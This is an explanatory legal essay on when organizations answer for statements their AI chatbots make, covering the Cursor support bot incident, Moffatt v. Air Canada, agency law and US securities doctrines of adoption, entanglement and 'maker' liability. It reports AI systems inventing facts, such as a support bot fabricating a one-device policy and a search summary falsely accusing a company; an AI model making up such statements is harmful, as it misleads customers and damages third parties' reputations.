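# When organizations become answerable for statements their AI systems make on their behalf

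## What it takes to hold an organization answerable for a statement

Businesses, public bodies and professionals now use AI systems to answer customers, summarize documents and write to the public in their name. When one of these systems gets something wrong, a court may have to decide whether the mistake counts as the organization's own statement, a step lawyers call attribution. The rules for attribution developed when people wrote every sentence, and since 2024 courts in Canada and Germany have had to apply them to AI-generated ones. Two companies are usually involved. The deployer puts the AI system in front of others for its own purposes, and the developer trained the underlying model.

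In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, found that switching from one computer to another logged them out. When one user asked customer support why, "Sam" replied by email that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to the technology site eWeek. Cursor had no such policy. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was an AI support bot and had made the explanation up, an error usually called hallucination. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder, then apologized on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and wrote that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

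### Five questions in one complaint

If one of those users had sued, a court might have had to decide whether the email was Anysphere's statement, somebody else's or nobody's, whether it was false, whether anyone was at fault for it, and whether the user relied on it, say by cancelling or by paying for a second subscription. If the user won on all of these points, the court would still have had to decide on a remedy, such as a refund, damages or a correction.

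Only the question of falsity is easy to answer here. The others are easily confused because a company that wants to avoid paying tends to raise them all at once, but a claim can fail on one and succeed on the rest. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a US defamation suit over ChatGPT's output, failed for two reasons, according to the law firm Benesch. The court did not think a reasonable reader would take the output as fact, because OpenAI had warned users that it might be inaccurate. The court also found no negligence by OpenAI. Both reasons would have defeated the claim even if ChatGPT's words counted as OpenAI's own. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small claim over a chatbot's wrong advice on refunds, also contains separate findings on accuracy, care, reliance and damages.

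The degree of fault required varies widely. Negligence requires carelessness. The English tort of deceit requires a false statement made without belief in its truth, and US securities fraud requires scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Under strict liability, the company answers for the statement however careful it was, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees a possible trend towards this standard in a recent German chatbot ruling.

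In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English private law applies to new technology, issued the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the *Legal Statement* suggests that a court assessing negligence should concentrate on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, and not on the output itself. On this view, fault depends on what people did in the months before the AI system produced a statement, which is a separate question from whether the statement is attributed to the organization. A deployer with excellent testing records might escape a negligence claim even though the statement would still count as its own.

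### How an organization comes to speak

An organization cannot write anything itself, so legal rules determine whose acts count as its own. The leading case is the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Two investment managers at a Hong Kong firm had used funds under its management to buy a large stake in a listed company, without the board's knowledge. The firm never gave the notice that New Zealand law required of large shareholders, and the court had to decide whether the firm knew it was a large shareholder. The judges held that it did, because the man who bought the shares knew. Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the rules for deciding whose acts count. He added that the ordinary rules sometimes give no answer, and a court must then work out which rule suits the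 statute it is applying. A chatbot's sentence could therefore, in principle, count as the company's statement under a consumer statute but not under a fraud rule.

For statements there are three older routes to attribution, and AI output sits awkwardly on each of them.

An organization is most directly answerable for what it publishes itself, such as its website, price list or annual report. Someone with authority approved the words and published them under the organization's name. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) contrasts a phone company, which carries whatever callers say, with a newspaper, which answers for its contents because it decides what to print. Nobody at Anysphere decided to publish Sam's sentence, and probably nobody there read it before the customer did.

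Some chatbots don't raise this problem. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that many use keyword matching and templates, so a person wrote each reply. They also note that older software has a finite list of possible responses, even if the list is too long to test in full. A large language model can produce any sentence in the language, so no one could list its replies and approve them in advance.

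An organization can also be answerable for statements made by its employees and other agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. Payment alone does not create this relationship. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith*, where a sponsor had paid $8,000 to the operator of a website that published a damaging email. The sponsor was not liable because it had no right to control what the operator published.

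Both parties to an agency relationship have to be persons, though, and a program isn't one. DeMott, writing just before the Restatement appeared, concluded that a program is instead an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user is in the same position as with any other broken tool. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who went off on a "frolic" of his own, but DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is nothing like that employee, so deployers can't use this defense.

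The instrument theory gives a clear answer on attribution that seems right, but it describes Sam less well. A typewriter prints what the typist meant to say, and a price garbled by a fax machine can be checked against the original. Sam's email had no original. The theory makes Anysphere bear the consequences of the email, but it can't establish what Anysphere knew or intended, which a claim in deceit or securities fraud requires.

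Other writers prefer to keep the language of agency. Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. They reason that a company would answer for errors in summaries written by people it hired, and that excusing the same errors from software would reward companies for replacing those people. Desai and Riedl think agency law is a poor direct fit, and use it as a list of harms for engineers to design against. Kolt (2026) finds it useful for diagnosing problems such as discretion and loyalty, but doubts that the usual solutions (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. The disagreement matters less for attribution, because the statement is attributed to the deployer whether the system is called an "instrument" or an "agent acting within its authority".

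The UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that consumer law makes them responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed it. But vicarious liability in tort, which makes an employer liable for its employee's wrongs, requires a person who committed the wrong. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system, and that no English case decides whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person.

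The remaining route covers words that an outsider wrote and the organization took on, as when a company sends investors a bank's flattering research report. US securities lawyers call this adoption when the company endorses the finished statement, and entanglement when it was deeply involved in preparing it. In both cases, an outside author wrote a text or draft that somebody at the company could have read. A chatbot's reply has no such author. The developer's staff did not write it, and they have probably never heard of the deployer's refund policy. Passing on words does not automatically make an organization responsible for them. Slaughter and May report the Taskforce's view that a person who only passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its contents, probably does not answer for its accuracy.

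A support bot differs greatly from that case because the deployer has done much more than pass a statement on. It chose the system, set it up and told customers to bring their questions to it. Unusually, it did all of this before the statement existed.

### How a deployed chatbot is put together

What the customer sees as one correspondent is a stack of parts from different companies.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
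| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Generates the reply piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training | Developer |
| Application | Connects the model to a chat window or inbox, searches documents, may filter replies | Vendor, or the deployer if it builds its own |
| System prompt | Sets role, tone and limits in standing instructions that users normally do not see | Deployer, often starting from a vendor's template |
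| Company documents | Supply the facts about prices, policies and products | Deployer |
| Presentation | Gives the bot a name, a logo, a place on the website and perhaps a warning | Deployer |

When a customer asks why the software keeps logging her out, a typical application searches the company's help pages for passages that resemble the question. It sends the best matches to the model, along with the system prompt and the question. The model generates a likely continuation, which the application displays or emails as the answer. Unless the application has a separate check, nothing compares the answer with the documents. If the search finds nothing about logouts, the model can still produce a fluent paragraph about a security policy.

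An error like Sam's could therefore have several causes. The help pages may not have covered logouts, the system prompt may have lacked an instruction to hand unfamiliar questions to a human, or the model may have been prone to guess. A deployer directly controls all of these except the model's tendency to guess, and even then it chose the model and could have tested it on questions that its documents don't answer.

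The CMA's advice to businesses is similar. They should think about what data the agent needs and how to prompt it, test it before launch, have people review its exchanges with customers, and refine prompts or workflows quickly when something goes wrong. If another company supplies the system, the business should check that the supplier has taken the appropriate steps.

Deployers can reasonably argue that they don't see the whole supply chain. Enyo Law, following the Taskforce, notes that no one does: the company supplying the AI may not know how a deployer will use it, and the deployer often can't tell why the model produced a given reply. That seems a good reason for deployers and vendors to settle in their contracts who pays for which failure, but a weaker reason for telling the customer that the statement came from someone else, since she sees less of the chain than anybody and never signed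 the vendor's contract. DLA Piper similarly concludes from the German ruling that a deployer may not be able to argue that its chatbot is a third party, or that the developer or vendor alone is responsible.

### Representations, promises and statements about outsiders

The kind of statement also matters, because different law applies to each kind. A representation is a statement of fact that someone may rely on, such as "you have 90 days to claim a refund" or Sam's sentence about one device per subscription. Misrepresentation law and consumer protection law cover representations, and the dispute is mainly about whether the statement was false.

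A promise is a commitment to do something, such as "we will refund you $40". Disputes over promises are about whether the commitment binds the organization, which depends on whether the speaker had authority to make it. A program has no authority of its own in the way that a sales manager does, so the customer may have to rely on apparent authority, which arises when an organization leads others to reasonably believe that the speaker has authority to bind it.

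The amount an organization owes can depend on whether a court treats the statement as a misrepresentation or a binding promise. Suppose a shop's chatbot offers a free $200 monitor with a $500 laptop that is worth $450, and the shop then refuses to hand over the monitor. If the court treats the offer as a misrepresentation, damages aim to put the buyer where she would have been without it, which is roughly $50. If the court treats it as a binding promise, she gets the monitor or its $200 value. Some businesses honor the statement without being asked. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive whose AI sales software misquoted prices and who honored what customers had been quoted.

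A damaging statement about an outsider is a different case because the injured party was not in the conversation. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google shows with search results. The summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Customers cancelled contracts, and Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million. Other people, not Wolf River, had relied on the summary. Defamation liability depends on whether the defendant published the words to other people, how the words affected the claimant's reputation, and how much the defendant was at fault.

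One reply can contain all of these. If Sam had blamed the logouts on a rival's defective security software and offered a free month as an apology, the customer could have complained about the explanation and claimed the month, and the rival could have sued over the accusation.

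## Adoption and entanglement in securities law

American courts worked out when a company is answerable for an outsider's statements mainly in disputes over stock analysts, who publish earnings forecasts that investors use to value a listed company's shares. Most analysts want to talk to the company before they publish. The company usually wants to talk too, because analysts are scarce and shares that nobody covers tend to trade at lower prices. *Securities Issuer Liability for Third Party Misstatements* (Meister, 2000) compares the relationship to an exchange in which the company gets coverage and the analyst gets answers to questions and comments on drafts.

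If the forecast turns out to be wrong and the share price falls, investors generally sue under Rule 10b-5. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, issued the rule in 1942 to prohibit fraud in buying and selling securities, including untrue statements of material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have found it significant. The investors need not have read the report, because courts have presumed since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a buyer in an active market relied on the price, which reflects whatever the public has heard, true or false. A fraud claim against the analyst fails for lack of scienter if he believed what he wrote, and the company will point out that it did not write the report.

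A company does not have to correct every mistake that outsiders publish about it. In *Electronic Specialty* (1969), a federal appeals court held that a company could leave a mistake in a *Wall Street Journal* column uncorrected if the mistake was not attributable to the company. The cases are more difficult when a company had some involvement in an outsider's report but did not essentially write it.

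### The Liggett case

Liggett & Myers was a tobacco company that had branched out into Scotch, dog food, watchbands and rugs. In 1969 its officers concluded that its shares were undervalued, partly because the financial world did not appreciate how much the company sold besides cigarettes. They hired a public relations firm and began an "analyst program". Executives met analysts to discuss the business, and Liggett officials read the analysts' draft reports and corrected errors.

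Liggett did well at first, earning a record $4.22 a share in 1971 and $1.00 in the first quarter of 1972, up from 81 cents a year earlier. Analysts began to forecast that 1972 earnings would be about 10% higher than 1971's. Liggett officials reviewed a number of reports containing that forecast. They corrected factual errors but either said nothing about the forecast or responded evasively.

Liggett's own budget assumed that earnings would rise only 2%, to $4.30 a share. Then April earnings fell to 3 cents a share, from 30 cents the previous April, and on May 15 the board received a new projection for the year of $3.95. The next day an executive told analysts in New York he was optimistic that most divisions would "continue to make good progress". In June the chief financial officer told a London audience that Liggett did not make earnings predictions, and then added that "we expect another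 good year in 1972". The public learned of the downturn on July 18, when Liggett announced first-half earnings of about $1.46 a share, down from $1.82. Eight trading days later, shares that investors had bought for around $60 were trading at $43.

In *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers, Inc.* (1980), Arnold Elkind sued on behalf of people who had bought the company's stock. He argued that a company that reviews and corrects analysts' drafts must say so when its own forecasts are lower than theirs. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted the principle but rejected the claim.

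The judges had "no doubt" that a company could involve itself so deeply in preparing outsiders' reports and projections that it took on a duty to correct material errors in them. This may happen when company officials, by their conduct, imply that what they have reviewed is true, or at least consistent with the company's views. The judges called such approval an "imprimatur".

Liggett had not gone that far. Its policy was not to comment on earnings forecasts, and the analysts knew it. An analyst who testified for Elkind said that "Analysts are not told about internal figures". Liggett's suggestions concerned facts and descriptions, and Elkind had not shown that the company left uncorrected any factual statement it believed to be wrong.

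However, a Liggett employee's notes from a meeting with analysts in about March 1972 include a statement that the 10% increase was possible and that "we see no reason why this cannot be done". The appeal judges called this damaging but uncharacteristic. They were also reviewing the trial judge's finding only for clear error, so the case protects companies less than it seems to. Another trial judge could have found from the same notes that Liggett had endorsed the forecast, and the appeal court might well have let that finding stand.

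If Liggett had been more involved in the analysts' forecasts, it would have had to publish its own forecast or warn them and the public that it did not share the analysts' optimism. Telling only the analysts would not have been enough, because a company that gives material inside information to some outsiders must give it to all of them. The Second Circuit recognized that a company that reviews analysts' drafts may mislead investors by implied approval if it lets a wrong figure pass, but may leak inside information if it corrects the figure.

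Liggett did leak some information. On July 17, the day before the announcement, its chief financial officer gave one analyst a "grudging" confirmation that earnings might well be down, and a contact of the analyst promptly sold 1,800 shares for customers. The judges held Liggett liable for this tip, even though it was true, but limited the damages to what the sellers had gained by it, roughly $17,000. The trial judge had awarded $740,000 before interest for this and an earlier conversation. Liggett owed nothing for staying silent about a forecast well above its own.

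Lawyers distinguish the duty to correct from a duty to update. As Meister explains, the duty to correct applies to a statement that was false when the company released it, for as long as it still influences the share price. The duty to update applies to a statement that was true when made but that later events have made misleading. The difference could have mattered to Liggett, whose forecast of $4.60 was arguably reasonable in March, after two good months, but was undermined by April's results. Meister describes an entangled company as liable if it fails to update a report that later becomes misleading, which seems to go further than the judges' words about correcting errors. The duty to update is also less firmly established in general. Mendelsohn and Brush (2015), in *Duties to Correct and Update*, discuss it only "to the extent it exists", and note that claims under both duties often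 concern forward-looking statements, which are uncertain from the start.

### Four theories

After *Elkind*, courts extended the idea to conduct rather different from Liggett's, and four theories emerged. Suppose an analyst is about to forecast that a pump manufacturer will earn $5 a share, while the company's finance director privately expects $3.

| Theory | When the company acts | What makes it answerable | The pump manufacturer |
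| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entanglement | Before publication | Involvement in preparing the report that implies agreement with it | The finance director rewrites pages of the draft and leaves the $5 alone, though she usually corrects forecasts |
| Adoption | Before publication, when the text is final | Agreement with the finished text | She reads the final draft and tells the analyst that the company agrees with it |
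| Ratification | After publication | Endorsement of the published report, in words or by conduct | Nobody at the company saw a draft, but it mails the report to investors |
| Conduit | Before publication | False facts, which it gives the analyst deliberately or recklessly | She invents a large order, and the analyst includes it in good faith |

Meister reserves "adoption" for approval before publication, whereas the SEC uses it for approval afterwards. It is simplest to call any endorsement of someone else's finished text "adoption", and to use "ratification" for adoption after publication.

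The conduit theory hardly requires attributing the analyst's statement to the company, because the company itself lied and the analyst only repeated the lie. In *Cirrus Logic* (1996), a suit against a semiconductor manufacturer, a federal judge in California noted that courts that required a company to have approved the analyst's report had assumed that it told the analyst the truth, and that if it lied, its approval doesn't matter. The manufacturer still won a conditional ruling on that allegation. In *Cooper v. Pickett* (1997), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company is liable if it makes misleading statements to analysts, intending those statements to reach the market.

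Another Californian judge refined the idea of ratification in *Cypress Semiconductor* (1995), reasoning that a company that hands out an analyst's report implies that the report is accurate, and that this implied statement can itself be false. A court can therefore hold the company to the implied statement without treating the forecast as the company's own or deciding who wrote what. The SEC took a similar position in its *Presstek* settlement of 1997, stating that a company that circulates a false report may be fully liable for it "even if it had no role whatsoever" in preparing it.

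Companies often comment on analysts' reports without distributing them. For example, an executive may tell callers that she is "comfortable" with the analysts' figures. According to Meister, the Third Circuit treated an expression of comfort as ratification in *Burlington Coat Factory* (1997), while the Fourth Circuit had found a company president's similar remark not actionable in *Herman v. Legent* (1995).

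### How much involvement is enough

Few people dispute that a company should answer for a report it expressly approved before publication, but courts disagree about whether most lesser forms of involvement are enough.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, Maryland and neighboring states, set a very demanding standard for entanglement in 1993. General Physics served the nuclear power industry and contractors of the US Department of Energy. According to Quimbee's *Raab v. General Physics Corp*, a short case brief, Goldman Sachs had recommended its shares in February 1992 while cautioning that a slowdown in new Department contracts had hurt the previous quarter. Investors later sued General Physics. Meister reads the decision as requiring complete control over the analyst's report, partly because analysts can misunderstand a company's remarks or take them out of context. The investors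 also had to specify who gave the analyst the company's information, how it was passed on, and how the company could have controlled what the analyst wrote. Few companies control what Goldman Sachs publishes about them, so if courts apply this standard strictly, entanglement will rarely make a company liable for an analyst's report.

The Ninth Circuit looked for a "two-way flow of information". Someone at the company had to have endorsed the analyst's conclusions, which the judges in *Eisenstadt v. Allen* (1997) called the analyst's "spin", and not just supplied the facts behind them. Most courts came to require investors to identify the forecast, the insider who adopted it, the dealings between insider and analyst, and the dates. A few judges also wanted the report to quote a company officer directly.

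Other judges have read *Elkind* more favorably to investors, in different ways. Some look at the kind of information the company reviewed. In *ICN/Viratek* (1996), a New York judge held that a company that corrected some errors in a report and knowingly left others was answerable for the report's contents. The judge in *Cypress Semiconductor* focused more on the impression the company's habits would give. An analyst may take a company's silence about a forecast as agreement if the company regularly comments on forecasts, but not if, like Liggett, it doesn't. In *Boston Technology* (1998), a Massachusetts judge thought it could be enough for the company to have "fostered" or "induced" the statement.

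These readings lead to different legal advice. If liability depends on the kind of information, a company can safely edit an analyst's product descriptions as long as it edits them thoroughly and leaves the forecasts alone. If liability depends on the company's habits, the company needs a firm policy on forecasts and must make sure analysts know about it, and one executive who breaks that policy at a lunch can put the company's protection at risk.

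The Supreme Court then made the doctrine less certain in *Central Bank* (1994), which held that private investors cannot use Rule 10b-5 to sue someone who merely aided another person's fraud. Companies argued that entanglement was only aiding, because the analyst had made the statement. Most of the lower courts that considered the argument rejected it. They reasoned that an analyst who believed the report lacks scienter, so if the company counted only as an aider, it could defraud the market through an innocent analyst and leave investors with nobody to sue. The law firm Simpson Thacher notes that the Second Circuit kept its "imprimatur" liability after *Central Bank*. At least one New York trial judge disagreed and held that only the person who makes a misleading statement can be liable for it.

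That narrower view gained support in 2011, when the Supreme Court held in *Janus* that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. Still, *Analyst Reports* (Jenkins, 2023) describes a case in which the Third Circuit allowed a claim over an officer's remarks that an analyst had only paraphrased, because the officer appeared to have controlled what he told the analyst.

### Meister's bright line

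Meister thought the word "entanglement" was part of the problem and proposed dropping it. Under his rule, investors would have to show that company officials reviewed the final contents of a report before publication and expressly agreed with them "in unmistakable language". Edits, hints and meaningful silences would not count. The rule covers only the period before publication, so a company that lied to an analyst or circulated a false report would still be liable.

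Meister tests his rule on an invented company, E.com. Its president, Smith, makes extensive factual edits to a draft report by an analyst, Jones, but declines to comment on the earnings forecast. He also tells Jones that he is "incredibly bullish", although E.com's internal projections are far lower. Jones publishes a favorable report, the share price rises, and an investor, Baker, buys in and loses his life savings. Under Meister's rule, E.com owes Baker nothing. Meister defends this result by arguing that people would behave differently if they knew the rule. Jones would press Smith to endorse the final draft and become suspicious if Smith refused. Investors would pay less for shares whose forecasts carried no endorsement. There would also be fewer lawsuits, and because express agreement is a single decisive act by the company, nobody could dismiss it as merely helping with someone else's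 fraud.

Much of this depends on some companies being willing to sign endorsements. Signing one exposes a company to fraud claims over a forecast it did not write, so its lawyers will probably advise against it. If every company refuses, Jones learns nothing from Smith's refusal. Moreover, Baker relied on the market price and could not tell from it which reports the company had endorsed.

Meister's rule is also in tension with his own objection to the complete-control standard. He objects that the standard would let companies guide analysts to wrong conclusions "with virtual impunity", but his rule leaves Smith free to do that, and he calls Smith's exchange with Jones "legally insignificant". His rule would also abandon part of *Elkind*. The Second Circuit was troubled by "Delphic pronouncements", remarks that create a false impression without stating anything untrue, and warned that a vague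 statement can still be misleading. Liggett won on this point too, but only because the appeal judges deferred to the trial judge, who had heard the speakers and some of their listeners. Meister's rule would certainly be more predictable, but companies would get most of the benefit.

### The SEC and hyperlinks

In April 2000, the month that article appeared, the SEC took the opposite position in guidance on electronic media. Companies had begun linking from their websites to analysts' reports and wanted to know whether a link made them liable for a report's contents. The SEC (2000) kept both theories and expressly declined to draw a bright line. The guidance focuses on adoption, which can be explicit or implicit and is the more likely problem with a link, and describes three kinds of evidence.

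One factor in whether a company has adopted a linked page is the context of the link. A company that introduces an outside page as "the best description of our business" has plainly endorsed it. A company that claims to lead the world in widgets and cites a magazine for this is using the magazine to support its own assertion. The SEC always treats a link as adoption if it appears in a prospectus or another document that securities law requires a company to file or deliver.

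The risk of confusion also matters. A company can reduce it with an intermediate screen telling visitors that they are leaving its site and that what follows is not the company's. Displaying the outside page within the company's own page increases the risk, because visitors may not notice that the source has changed.

The last kind of evidence is presentation, which includes the choice of what to link to. If a company links to an unrepresentative article when plenty of material on the subject is available, the link may be an endorsement. The same is true if the company adds and removes links according to whether the coverage is flattering. Even a larger typeface or a different color can suggest that the company favors one source over the rest.

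The ICI (2000), the trade association of the US fund industry, objected that the SEC had put its interpretation into effect while still asking for comments on it. Fidelity, the Bond Market Association and others complained that an approach based on all the facts and circumstances left companies uncertain and could lead them to give investors less useful information.

The SEC's *Commission Guidance on the Use of Company Web Sites* (2008) responded to such worries with more explanation and examples, but no firmer rule. The key question became whether the link and the linked material together create "a reasonable inference" that the company has approved or endorsed the material. The SEC assumed that a company links to a page because it thinks visitors may find it interesting. How much more a visitor may infer depends largely on how selective the company has been. A company that links to one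 article full of praise for its management should consider explaining where the article comes from and why the link is there. If it links to all its recent coverage, good and bad, the heading "Recent News Articles" may be explanation enough. The audience also matters. A detergent manufacturer that sends customers to a site about clothing care is in a different position from one that sends investors to an analyst's report.

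Exit notices and disclaimers give companies only limited protection. In the SEC's example, a company links to the one favorable analyst's report about it without mentioning the many unfavorable ones. Visitors may infer that the company endorses the report even if they have clicked through a notice that they are leaving the site. A disclaimer does not protect a company that knows a linked report is materially false, or is reckless about whether it is. The SEC had explained in 2000 that otherwise unscrupulous companies could show investors false statements without fear of liability, as long as they attached a disclaimer. Leaving out an exit notice does not by itself mean that a company has adopted the linked page.

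This seems a sensible way to treat links. A disclaimer is evidence of what the company meant to convey, but the company's choice of what to show is often better evidence. The drawback is the uncertainty that the fund industry complained of. The releases also give only the SEC's own view, which courts may not follow. And as the SEC pointed out, an investor who establishes adoption must still prove the rest of a fraud claim.

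### Other people's posts and testimonials

By 2008 companies were also running blogs and shareholder forums, where outsiders could write on the company's own site. The SEC treated these outsiders much as the court in *Electronic Specialty* had treated the newspaper. A company is not responsible for what they post and need not correct it, unless it has adopted the post or become entangled in it. The company is responsible for posts by employees who represent it, even if they claim to write as individuals. It also cannot make visitors agree, as a condition of entry, not to base investment decisions on what they read there.

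FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, applied both tests to social media in its Regulatory Notice 10-06 (2010). A customer's post on a brokerage firm's page is not normally the firm's communication, but it becomes one if the firm helped to prepare it (entanglement) or endorsed it (adoption). In a further notice in 2017, FINRA said that a firm's representative adopts a customer's favorable comment merely by "liking" or sharing it.

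Investment advisers faced stricter rules. In 2008, an adviser still committed a fraudulent act by referring to a client's testimonial in an advertisement, and the SEC warned advisers to think carefully before linking to outside posts. The SEC's December 2020 marketing rule replaced that ban and allows testimonials subject to disclosure and other conditions. The SEC uses adoption and entanglement to decide when someone else's review becomes the adviser's advertisement. An adviser can let the public comment on its page without being responsible for every comment, but if it deletes the bad reviews and keeps the good ones, the remaining reviews may count as its own.

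FINRA told its members in 2024 that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system produces them. Under this approach, no one has to prove that the firm was involved in AI-generated text or approved it, because FINRA does not treat the AI system as an outsider.

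## Who makes a statement, and whose knowledge counts

In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), a dispute about mutual funds, the Supreme Court decided who makes a statement. Janus Capital Group, a listed company, had created the funds and organized them as a trust, the Janus Investment Fund. The Fund belonged to its investors and had its own board of trustees. It hired Janus Capital Management, a subsidiary of the listed company, to choose investments and run its daily business. The subsidiary's employees allegedly drafted the Fund's prospectuses. All 17 of the Fund's officers were vice presidents of the subsidiary, but only one trustee had ties to the subsidiary.

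Several prospectuses suggested that the managers would discourage market timing, a legal strategy in which traders exploit the fact that a fund usually sets its price only once a day, at a cost to the fund's other investors. In September 2003 New York's attorney general accused the two Janus companies of secretly arranging to let some traders do it. Investors pulled money out of the funds, which threatened the management fees, and Janus Capital Group's shares fell from $17.68 to $13.50 in under four weeks. Its shareholders sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that the management company had made the misleading statements in the Fund's prospectuses.

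They lost by five votes to four. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids anyone "to make any untrue statement of a material fact", and Justice Thomas read the word "make" narrowly. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the maker is whoever has "ultimate authority" over a statement's content and over whether and how it is released. Anyone else can only make suggestions. Thomas compared the management company to a speechwriter, who may draft the whole speech while the speaker controls its content. The Fund had filed the prospectuses, and nothing in them indicated that any statement came from the management company, so the Fund alone had made the statements.

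Thomas also wanted to keep the test narrow because Congress never expressly gave investors the right to sue under Rule 10b-5; courts inferred it. Outside securities law, judges have less reason to be so restrictive.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that in ordinary English several people can make the same statement. He also imagined managers who write a false prospectus and fool their own board. Under the majority's rule, only the board makes the statement, and the board believes it. Nobody has then knowingly made a false statement, so the SEC, which can pursue people who aid a fraud, could not pursue the managers because there was no fraud to aid. The majority replied only that it was not deciding whether another section of the statute covers people who act through innocent intermediaries.

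### Paid articles after Janus

Entanglement is hard to reconcile with this decision. Janus Capital Management was as involved in preparing the prospectuses as any company in the analyst cases, yet the Court held that it did not make the statements in them. Adoption is easier to reconcile, because a company that endorses a finished report makes its own statement. Thomas wrote that hosting a document on a website does not by itself show that the host "adopts the document as its own statement", so he seems to have assumed that other conduct might.

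Lower courts have had to work this out in suits over paid stock promotion. A marketing firm called DreamTeam placed flattering articles about small drug companies on investor websites without disclosing that the companies had paid for them. One client was CytRx, which had 17 employees and one main cancer drug. Investors alleged that CytRx executives edited and approved about fourteen articles, and that the share price rose from $2.25 to $8.35 in the three months before the company sold new shares. A writer DreamTeam had tried to recruit reported that CytRx's management rewrote about a quarter of one of his drafts.

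Chief Judge George King of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the claims over the articles in *In Re CytRx Corporation Securities Litigation* (2015). DreamTeam's writers had drafted the articles and had not attributed any statement to CytRx. King found the allegation that executives had "reviewed, edited and approved" them too general, and the investors needed to show how much control each executive had over each article. The recruit's drafts did not help the investors, because he had never meant to publish them.

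King added that a company has no duty to correct a statement it did not make. If he is right, private investors can no longer rely on the duty to correct that the judges described in *Elkind*. He also doubted whether the conduit theory had survived. However, he let the investors try again with more detail. CytRx also still had to defend some of its own statements, including an assurance that it had done nothing to manipulate its share price.

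Later in 2015 a federal judge in Oregon reached the opposite result for another DreamTeam client, Galena Biopharma. According to the complaint, a writer submitted a draft, DreamTeam forwarded it, and two Galena officers edited and approved it before the writer could publish it and collect $300. In the opinion, available on Justia, the judge held that on these allegations Galena and the two officers were the makers of the statements. The bylines carried little weight because no reasonable reader would think that somebody named "Kingmaker" or "Wonderful Wizard" was speaking. If the hired writers were the makers, companies could pay others to publish falsehoods while keeping final control over the text.

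The judge noted that the complaint did not show who had made DreamTeam's blog and social media posts, because it did not address whether Galena had approved them.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, then held in a suit against Galectin Therapeutics that paying for an article does not make a company its maker. Its opinion, also on Justia (2016), distinguishes *Galena* and *CytRx* because executives there controlled the articles. That description fits *CytRx* poorly, since King had dismissed the claims over the articles because the investors had not shown enough control. The Third Circuit was more favorable to investors in a 2023 suit against Prudential Financial, the case about paraphrased remarks from *Analyst Reports*.

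In private suits, a company can probably still be liable if it has the final say over an outsider's text, or if the text passes on the company's own remarks. Editing a draft or paying for an article is probably not enough.

### Passing on someone else's falsehood

In October 2009 Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed two prospective investors the false claim that a company called Waste2Energy had "confirmed assets" of $10 million. He testified that his supervisor had told him to send the emails. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the supervisor had also supplied the main content and approved the emails. A federal appeals court therefore decided that the supervisor was the maker of the statement, even though Lorenzo had signed the emails.

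The SEC had fined Lorenzo $15,000 and barred him from the industry for life. He appealed to the Supreme Court, which ruled against him 6–2 in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). The Court held that a person who sends investors a false statement with intent to defraud can violate Rule 10b-5(a) and (c), which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, even if that person did not make the statement. NYU's *Lorenzo v. SEC* explains that the appeals courts had disagreed about this. Breyer wrote the majority opinion this time, and Thomas dissented.

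The Lorenzo decision may not extend to less blatant conduct. Sidley Austin's *The SEC's Enforcement Action Against Lorenzo* (2019) points out that the Court considered his behavior "a paradigmatic example of securities fraud" and accepted that narrower readings might suit other facts. An employee who copies a chatbot's invented sales figure into an email to investors is in much the same position as Lorenzo if they know it is invented, but not if they honestly believe it.

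### Who made the chatbot's sentence?

Suppose the pump manufacturer from the analyst example puts a chatbot on its investor page. An investor asks about new orders, and the chatbot replies that the company has signed a $200 million contract with a Gulf utility. There is no such contract, but the investor buys shares. The chat format doesn't bar a claim. *Socially Acceptable Securities Fraud* (Hurt, 2024) notes that Rule 10b-5 applies whatever the format or platform, and courts have treated executives' tweets just like formal company statements. Under *Janus*, the court would have to determine who had ultimate authority over the chatbot's statement.

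When a manufacturer's chatbot answers an investor's question, deciding who made the statement could start with who controlled its content. The developer trained the model, which influenced how it phrases its answers and how readily it guesses, but knew nothing about the manufacturer's orders. The manufacturer approved the system prompt and chose the documents. It could have limited the chatbot to quoting published filings or told it to refuse questions about contracts. The investor chose the question but had no control over the answer, and the model is not a "person or entity".

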